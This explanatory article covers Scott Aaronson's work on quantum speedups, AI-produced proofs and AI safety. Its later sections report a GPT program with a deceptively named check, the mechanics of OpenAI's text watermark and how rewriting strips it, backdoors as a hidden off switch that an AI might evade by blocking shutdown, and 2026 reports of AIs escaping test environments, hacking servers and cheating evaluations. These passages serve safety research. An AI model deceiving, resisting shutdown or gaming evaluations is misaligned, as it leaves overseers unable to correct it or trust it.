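Sycamore produced a million samples in about 200 seconds, and Google's team estimated that the largest supercomputer of the time would need 10,000 years to do the same. IBM replied almost immediately that the same supercomputer could do it in two and a half days by storing the amplitudes on its hard drives. Feng Pan, Keyang Chen and Pan Zhang later produced a million samples with a comparable score in about 15 hours on 512 graphics processors. They represented the circuit as a tensor network, which is a network of small tables of numbers, and saved work by aiming for Sycamore's low score instead of a perfect one. In 2024 another Chinese team used 1,432 graphics processors to produce such samples faster than Sycamore had.

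The 2019 claim therefore no longer holds against the best ordinary methods, although Sycamore did perform the task. Later devices have more qubits and fewer errors. USTC's Zuchongzhi 3.0 ran circuits on 83 qubits, and Google's Willow chip has 105. The last column of the table gives each team's own estimate for a leading supercomputer.

| Date | Device | Task | Time on the device | Estimated ordinary time |
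|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2019 | Sycamore | Random circuits | 200 seconds | 10,000 years |
| December 2024 | Willow | Random circuits | Under 5 minutes | 10^25 years |
| March 2025 | Zuchongzhi 3.0 | Random circuits | A few hundred seconds | 6.4 billion years |
| October 2025 | Willow | Quantum Echoes | About 2 hours | About 3 years |

The estimates assume that nobody will find a better algorithm, and the 10,000-year estimate proved wrong because someone did. But the margins for the newer random-circuit experiments are so large that an improvement like the one after 2019 would not close them. It is reasonable to say that quantum computers have an advantage on this task over every known method for ordinary computers.

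Quantum Echoes has the smallest margin in the table, but it comes closer to useful science. Google's team ran a circuit forwards, disturbed one qubit, ran the circuit backwards and measured how far the disturbance had spread. The result is an average instead of a list of random strings, so another good quantum computer could repeat the experiment and compare results.

The team also made progress on error correction with Willow. Each time they enlarged the grid of physical qubits protecting one qubit of data, the error rate fell by about half. Large quantum computers can't work unless errors fall as the grid grows. Recht is unimpressed and says that existing machines do nothing useful and have never factored a number larger than 15. Sampling experiments don't address that complaint, because quantum supremacy doesn't require the task to be useful.

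### Random inputs and the Aaronson-Ambainis theorem

Simon's and Shor's algorithms rely on a pattern in the input. Aaronson and Andris Ambainis made a conjecture about polynomials that, if true, would rule out exponential speedups for yes-or-no questions when the input is a random string of bits. The startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced a proof of the conjecture on 6 November 2026.

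The conjecture is about polynomials of degree d whose variables are bits and whose values always lie between 0 and 1. The influence of a bit is the change in the polynomial's value when that bit flips, squared and averaged over all inputs. According to the conjecture, if the polynomial's variance is at least some fixed amount, at least one bit has an influence of at least 1 divided by a fixed power of d, however many bits there are. Aaronson (2026) reported in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* that the new proof gives a bound of about 1/d^6.

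PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) gives the example polynomial 0.1 + 0.5x4 + 0.2x1x2 + 0.1x3. Flipping x4 always changes the value by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25. The influence of x3 is 0.01. Flipping x1 changes the value by 0.2, but only when x2 is 1, so its influence is 0.02, and x2 has the same influence for the same reason. Since x4 has the most influence, someone who could read just one bit should read that one.

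A quantum algorithm that makes T queries outputs yes with a probability that is a polynomial of degree at most 2T in the input bits. An ordinary algorithm can estimate this probability by reading the most influential bit, substituting its value, and repeating with the polynomial that remains. The influences of all the bits add up to at most the degree, and reading a bit removes its share of the total on average. By the theorem, each share is fairly large, so the influential bits soon run out. The polynomial is then nearly constant, and its value is roughly the probability that the quantum algorithm outputs yes. For most inputs, the number of bits the ordinary algorithm has to read is at most a fixed power of T.

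This supports the episode's caution about speedups without structure, and it proves what had previously been only a widely shared belief. Its scope is narrow, though. Swayne (2026), in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups*, stresses that it limits how often a computer reads the data, not how long it computes. Working out which bit is most influential could take an enormous amount of time.

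Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, wrote on X that "the dream of quantum supremacy is dead". Aaronson replied that the theorem rules out only a kind of speedup that he and Ambainis already thought impossible. The theorem doesn't affect Shor's algorithm, because its input repeats, or simulations of physics and chemistry, which mostly don't use black boxes. Takashi Yamakawa and Mark Zhandry showed in 2022 that an exponential speedup is possible even on random inputs if the task is to find a solution and not just to answer yes or no.

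The proof came from a research system that PSI had built around copies of a non-public Anthropic model. The system completed the proof on the third day of its run, and the proof checker Lean accepted every step. PSI then gave the system related problems, and while working on them it improved the original result twice. Aaronson did not know how much of the success was due to PSI's software and how much to the model.

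People had been working on the problem for years. In August 2026 Guy Blanc, Jordan Docter, Carmen Strassle and Li-Yang Tan had proved that quantum algorithms that make their queries in a fixed number of parallel rounds have no exponential speedup on random inputs. They also went through PSI's proof and wrote an explanation of it for other experts. Aaronson was satisfied to have been right but disappointed that humans had not found the proof first. He thought they very likely would have found one with a few more years.

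### A new quantum algorithm for lattices

Anthropic published another quantum speedup on 30 November 2026. *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) reported that unreleased Claude models had found it. The speedup concerns lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers use lattices in systems meant to replace RSA before anyone can run Shor's algorithm on a large scale.

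Many of these systems rely on a problem called learning with errors (LWE), in which an attacker must find secret numbers from a long list of linear equations that are each slightly wrong. School algebra would find the secret if the equations were exact, but combining equations makes the errors add up until they hide the answer. The US standards for key exchange (ML-KEM) and digital signatures (ML-DSA) save space by using equations with an algebraic pattern, so that one row of coefficients determines a whole block of rows. The size of a block is called the degree, n, and the number of blocks in each direction is the rank, k.

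Anthropic's algorithm exploits this pattern. For a fixed rank, its running time is quasi-polynomial, meaning that it grows like n raised to a multiple of log n. Ignoring constants, doubling n from 256 to 512 raises n^(log n) from 2^64 to 2^81, but raises 2^n from 2^256 to 2^512. Before the paper came out, Aaronson (2026) concluded in *Now It Can Be Told* that these structured problems could no longer count as hard for quantum computers. He recalled asking, when the US standards agency settled on them in 2022, why people didn't accept larger keys in return for less structure.

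The constants and the rank matter a great deal. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by cryptographers whom Anthropic had briefed, estimated that the attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations even against the weakest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The best earlier attacks need far fewer, and even those are far out of reach. Both standards also keep n at 256 and add security by increasing k, and the attack's running time is exponential in a power of k. In an update quoted in Tsai's *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (2026), Aaronson said that the effect on encryption might depend strongly on whether someone can improve the dependence on k.

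CIRG expects better versions of the attack soon, but still recommends continuing the move away from RSA, which a quantum computer could break with far fewer operations. It also recommends combining systems based on different kinds of mathematics. In *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, Ryan (2026) tells organisations already using the standards to do nothing for now, because a rushed change is more likely to expose their data than the attack is.

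Like Shor's algorithm, the new one works because its problem has a pattern. Anthropic found no better quantum attack on lattices without the pattern, and some of its other results strengthen the case that those lattices are secure. This fits the episode's general account of where speedups come from. But the pattern looked harmless when the US agency chose its standards, so the lack of a known speedup for a structured problem is weak evidence that none exists.

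## What did Aaronson think about AI and its safety at the time?

The Cartesian Cafe episode discusses AI too briefly to be a good guide to Aaronson's views on it. He said far more in a lecture to his university's Effective Altruism club about a week before the episode came out. Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good with limited money and effort, and many of them see AI as a threat to human survival. The edited transcript, *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*, appeared on 28 November 2022. He had been working on AI safety for five months.

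### Why OpenAI hired a complexity theorist

Aaronson's job at OpenAI grew out of comments on his blog, where several readers asked what it would take to get him to work on AI alignment. He answered that money mattered less than finding a technical question, even a small one, on which he had an unusual angle. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's safety group, saw the exchange and wrote to ask whether he was serious. In *OpenAI!*, the June 2022 post announcing the move, Aaronson described his task as finding out what computational complexity could contribute to alignment, "if anything". He planned to stay for a year, working mostly from Texas and keeping 30% of his time for quantum computing, but he stayed for two. The podcast Clearer Thinking still described him as on leave in May 2024, and the newsletter OSV dates his time on the alignment team to 2022–2024.

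OpenAI's staff were interested in results like IP = PSPACE, a 1990 theorem showing that a weak computer can learn the answer to any problem in PSPACE by questioning a powerful computer it doesn't trust. Aaronson's example is an alien who claims that White can always win at chess. We could never check every game, but a short conversation could convince us, even if we thought the alien was a liar. The method turns the claim into statements about polynomials. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points, so asking about random points will almost certainly catch a liar.

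In AI safety, the weak computer would be a person and the alien an AI. Paul Christiano, a former student of Aaronson's who helped start OpenAI's safety group, had already brought this idea into the field. But Aaronson told Filan that he never managed to make it more than an analogy. He explained in the lecture that we mostly know how to verify a program only when we can state mathematically what it should do, and nobody can do that for "the AI being nice to humans". Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, kept asking him for such a definition in their weekly calls. Aaronson promised to keep thinking about it and worked on smaller problems.

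### Experiments or theory

Aaronson had known about the alignment movement since about 2006 but had kept his distance because, even if he accepted the danger, he could see nothing useful to do about it. He never thought superhuman AI was impossible.

Aaronson thought a science needs either experiments or a rigorous mathematical theory, because researchers need an external way to find out when they are wrong. Quantum computing had a theory decades before it had interesting machines. Deep learning, the method behind modern AI, has little theory but a huge amount of data. Alignment had neither, and Aaronson saw a risk of "cult-like dynamics", where people work on whatever the leaders consider important.

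He thought that GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E 2 had changed this. They were too weak to threaten humanity, but researchers could test safety measures on them. His best example was an experiment by Collin Burns, Haotian Ye, Dan Klein and Jacob Steinhardt. If a language model is given a series of questions with false answers, it tends to continue with more false answers. The team found that the model's inner layers still represented the true answer, which later layers then overrode. This suggests a kind of lie detector for AI. Aaronson pointed out that nobody knew whether the method would work more generally, and that the model might represent only what its training text treated as true.

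### "Reform" alignment and the orthodox reply

In the lecture, Aaronson described two communities that "despise each other". People in AI ethics worry mainly about existing systems, for example that they repeat racist material or make greedy companies richer. People in what he called "orthodox" alignment worry mainly that a superintelligent AI will kill everyone. In their standard story, a factory owner tells an AI to make as many paperclips as possible, and it turns the solar system into paperclips. Aaronson admitted that he was radically oversimplifying.

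He called his position "reform" alignment, as opposed to "orthodox", after two branches of Judaism. He wanted one field to cover every worry about AI, from current misuse to human extinction, and to make progress that other scientists could recognise. He argued for working on current systems because, if models like GPT lead gradually to dangerous AI, methods for controlling these models should lead to methods for controlling dangerous AI. If the models don't lead to dangerous AI, he told Filan, there may be less to worry about. This last step is weak because dangerous AI could also come from a different kind of system, and then the earlier work might not help.

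Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known orthodox thinker, had warned about AI for over 20 years and by 2022 thought that humanity was almost certainly doomed. When people proposed safety measures, he replied that the AI would be smart enough to foresee them and find a way around them. He thought experiments on weak models wouldn't reveal the problem, because a dangerous system could behave well until it was strong enough to take over.

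Aaronson called this a "fully general counterargument". If it defeats every possible safety measure, nothing can be done, so he preferred to work on the futures in which people have time to learn from mistakes. He also thought those futures more likely, because he expected AI to be bad at deception before it was good at it. For example, someone had asked GPT for a sorting program that secretly treated the number five differently. The program contained a condition called "not five" that actually checked whether the number was five, which Aaronson considered deception at the level of a preschooler.

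The first argument is only about where to spend effort, and Filan pointed out that Yudkowsky also wants people to work on the problem, however poor the odds. The disagreement therefore depends mostly on the second argument. Gradual improvement helps only if people notice the early attempts and respond in time. An audience member suggested that repeated testing would favour AIs that were good at fooling tests, and Aaronson agreed.

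### Scaling and the forecast about lemmas

Aaronson had not expected models this capable by 2022. He recalled thinking that the futurist Ray Kurzweil's prediction that machines would reach human intelligence once they had enough computing power was "the stupidest thesis I've ever heard". He now thought Kurzweil had been much closer to the truth than most people expected. GPT-3, with about 175 billion parameters, was trained only to predict the next word, but it could solve high-school mathematics problems and write essays that he thought would get at least a B in most courses.

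Aaronson left open how far scaling would go. Sceptics often cited silly mistakes, such as GPT-3's confident answer that a two-legged cheetah would outrun a four-legged zebra. He replied that each version fixed many of the previous one's mistakes, so it was risky to base a case against AI on them. He took a possible shortage of training text more seriously, though he noted that more computation could often get more out of the same text.

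His most specific forecast was that "maybe in five years" people like him would use AI as a research assistant, at least to prove lemmas, the smaller results needed to prove a theorem. This happened in less than three years. In *The QMA Singularity*, Aaronson (2025) reported that GPT-5 had supplied a key step in a proof about QMA, the quantum version of NP. He and Freek Witteveen needed to show that the largest eigenvalue of a changing matrix, a measure of how strongly the matrix can stretch a vector, could not stay extremely close to 1 for long. After a few wrong attempts and corrections, GPT-5 suggested tracking a single quantity that becomes enormous when any eigenvalue gets close to 1.

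Aaronson said the idea should have been obvious to him and Witteveen, and that they would probably have found it within a week or two. But he thought it was a very big deal that an AI could fill such gaps. In a passage that Willison (2025) quoted, he added that AI could "help you get unstuck" but almost certainly couldn't write a whole research paper.

AI soon passed that limit. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) described papers whose main results came entirely from AI. That September an OpenAI model, building on an approach by human mathematicians, had solved a version of the Navier–Stokes problem by showing that the equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time, at least when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. In *Podcast about the Topic*, Aaronson (2026) recorded that OpenAI released 372 results in one day in October. One was a proof of the Unique Games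 Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are NP-hard even to solve approximately. Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked on the conjecture since about 2009.

Aaronson's 2022 forecast was much too cautious. He had imagined an AI assistant for the routine parts of his papers, but by September 2026 he no longer expected that anyone would ever need him to prove another theorem.

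### How the watermark works

Aaronson's main project at OpenAI was a watermark for text. He reasoned that most harmful uses of a language model, from cheating on essays to mass propaganda, depend on hiding the model's involvement. OpenAI could instead have kept a searchable record of everything its models wrote, but searches might reveal what other users had been doing. Or it could have trained another AI to recognise machine-written text, but such detectors make mistakes, and detection gets harder as language models get better at imitating people.

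A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and the software around it normally picks one at random. Aaronson replaced this random choice with one that depends on a secret key. For each candidate token i, a cryptographic function takes the key, the last few tokens and the candidate, and returns a number r_i between 0 and 1 that looks random to anyone without the key. The software then picks the token with the largest value of r_i^(1/p_i), where p_i is the probability the model gave token i. Filan's interview gives this rule, and the lecture describes the same idea in words.

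Suppose two candidate tokens have probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and their numbers are 0.5 and 0.9. The first gets 0.5^1.25, or about 0.42, and the second gets 0.9^5, or about 0.59. The second token wins, although its probability is lower.

The second token wins 20% of the time, as it should. When the first token's number is r, the second needs a number above r^(1/4) to win. For r = 0.5 that is 0.84, which leaves a 16% chance. The average of r^(1/4) over all values from 0 to 1 is 4/5, so the second token's overall chance is 1/5. With any number of tokens, each wins with exactly the probability the model gave it, so the watermark doesn't make the writing worse. It does make the output repeatable, because the same context always produces the same numbers. OpenAI could mix in some truly random choices, though this would weaken the signal.

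To check a text, someone with the key recalculates r for each token and adds up ln(1/(1−r)), where ln is the natural logarithm. They don't need the prompt or the model's probabilities. In the example, the chosen token contributes ln 10, or about 2.3, while the other would have contributed 0.7. In text without the watermark, r is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so the average contribution is 1. Watermarked text scores higher because tokens with a large r are chosen more often, and the size of the difference depends on how uncertain the model was.

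| Probabilities of the candidates | Average score without watermark | Average score with watermark |
|---|---|---|
| One certain token | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 1.00 | 1.38 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| Four at 0.25 each | 1.00 | 2.08 |

If every token in a 200-token passage were a choice between two options with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the watermarked version would score about 275 on average. Other text would score about 200, usually give or take 14, so the two would be easy to tell apart. But a list of prime numbers can carry hardly any watermark, because the model has almost no choice about what to write. Aaronson proved that the length needed to detect the watermark grows with the inverse square of the model's average uncertainty, so halving the uncertainty requires four times as much text. In tests of a prototype by Jan Hendrik Kirchner, an OpenAI engineer, a few hundred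 tokens seemed to be enough.

Changing a few words affects only the tokens near them, so most of the watermark signal survives. Thorough rewriting weakens it much more and can remove it. If OpenAI keeps the key secret, everyone has to trust its answers about where a text came from, but if it publishes the key, people can remove or forge the watermark more easily. Aaronson wanted a version that anyone could check but only OpenAI could insert, but he did not know how to build one.

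### What became of it

In 2022 Aaronson hoped that OpenAI would include the watermark in future GPT releases and that other companies would follow. OpenAI was still undecided in April 2023. In August 2024 the company confirmed it had an accurate text watermark but had not released it. It said people could get round the watermark by rewording or translating the text, and that detection might stigmatise people who use AI to write in a second language. When he joined OpenAI, Aaronson had admitted he couldn't prove the company wasn't hiring him for appearances. Kirchner's prototype suggests that OpenAI took the work seriously, but the company could still decide not to use a safety measure it had developed.

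Google began watermarking text from its Gemini chatbot in 2024, using a different method called SynthID. In a test on about 20 million responses, users rated watermarked and ordinary text about equally, which supports Aaronson's point that a watermark need not reduce quality. The EU's AI Act requires companies to mark AI-generated content, including text, in a way that machines can detect. This requirement was originally due to take effect in August 2026. China has required labels on AI-generated text since September 2025, while California's transparency law covers images, video and audio but not text. Unlike a label stored in a file, a statistical watermark remains when someone copies the words into another document.

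Watermarking doesn't help with models that people run on their own computers, because they can leave the watermark out. Aaronson told Filan that watermarking would work best while a few companies had all the leading models, and that by 2027 anyone would be able to run a model as good as the best of 2023 or 2024.

His other main idea was a hidden off switch. Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir had shown how to give certain small neural networks a backdoor, a secret input that triggers strange behaviour. To find the backdoor, even someone who could see every number in the network would have to solve a problem that cryptographers believe is hard. Aaronson suggested using such a backdoor to shut down a dangerous AI, which would not know how to remove it. He recognised that an AI might get round this by training a replacement for itself or by blocking its own shutdown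 command. Goldwasser, Vaikuntanathan and two other colleagues have since shown that it is possible to remove a backdoor from some kinds of model without finding it.

### What has he changed his mind about?

In 2023 Aaronson described AI as one ingredient in a "stew of worries" that also included climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics. In September 2026 he wrote that Yudkowsky had been right, and he himself wrong, about the greatest challenge facing civilisation. He thought the Singularity, the point at which AI progress transforms the world beyond recognition, had already started.

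He had told Filan that he would be more frightened by an AI that deceived people for some purpose of its own, copied itself over the internet or covered its tracks. In August 2026 he noted that AIs were breaking out of their test environments and hacking into servers to steal data. He took some comfort that they were trying to cheat on evaluations rather than pursuing strange goals of their own. These incidents fit both his prediction that limited misbehaviour would come before catastrophe and the orthodox warning that AIs would work around human controls to reach a goal. We can't tell from them whether a much stronger system would give any warning.

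Aaronson still wants evidence before he changes his mind, and says that people now have to accept only "the front-page news". This standard protected him from many bad predictions, but it also meant he accepted the scale of the problem years after Yudkowsky did, a delay that matters if alignment takes a long time to solve.

Aaronson has also become more willing to pressure AI companies. In the 2022 lecture he left regulation mostly to others and praised his OpenAI colleagues as "extremely serious about safety". In October 2026 he wanted mathematicians and computer scientists to hold the companies' "feet to the fire" over alignment and the pace of AI progress. But he rejected the idea that companies should avoid open mathematics problems to protect mathematicians' careers.

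Aaronson does not share Yudkowsky's pessimism about research. He encourages mathematicians to move into alignment, and in autumn 2026 he was teaching a new course at the University of Texas called AI Alignment Theory. The first reading is Yudkowsky's list of reasons to expect disaster, and later ones include work by people who think such fears are exaggerated. Students present papers and debate them, as in a humanities seminar, because alignment still has no standard textbook or accepted mathematical theory.
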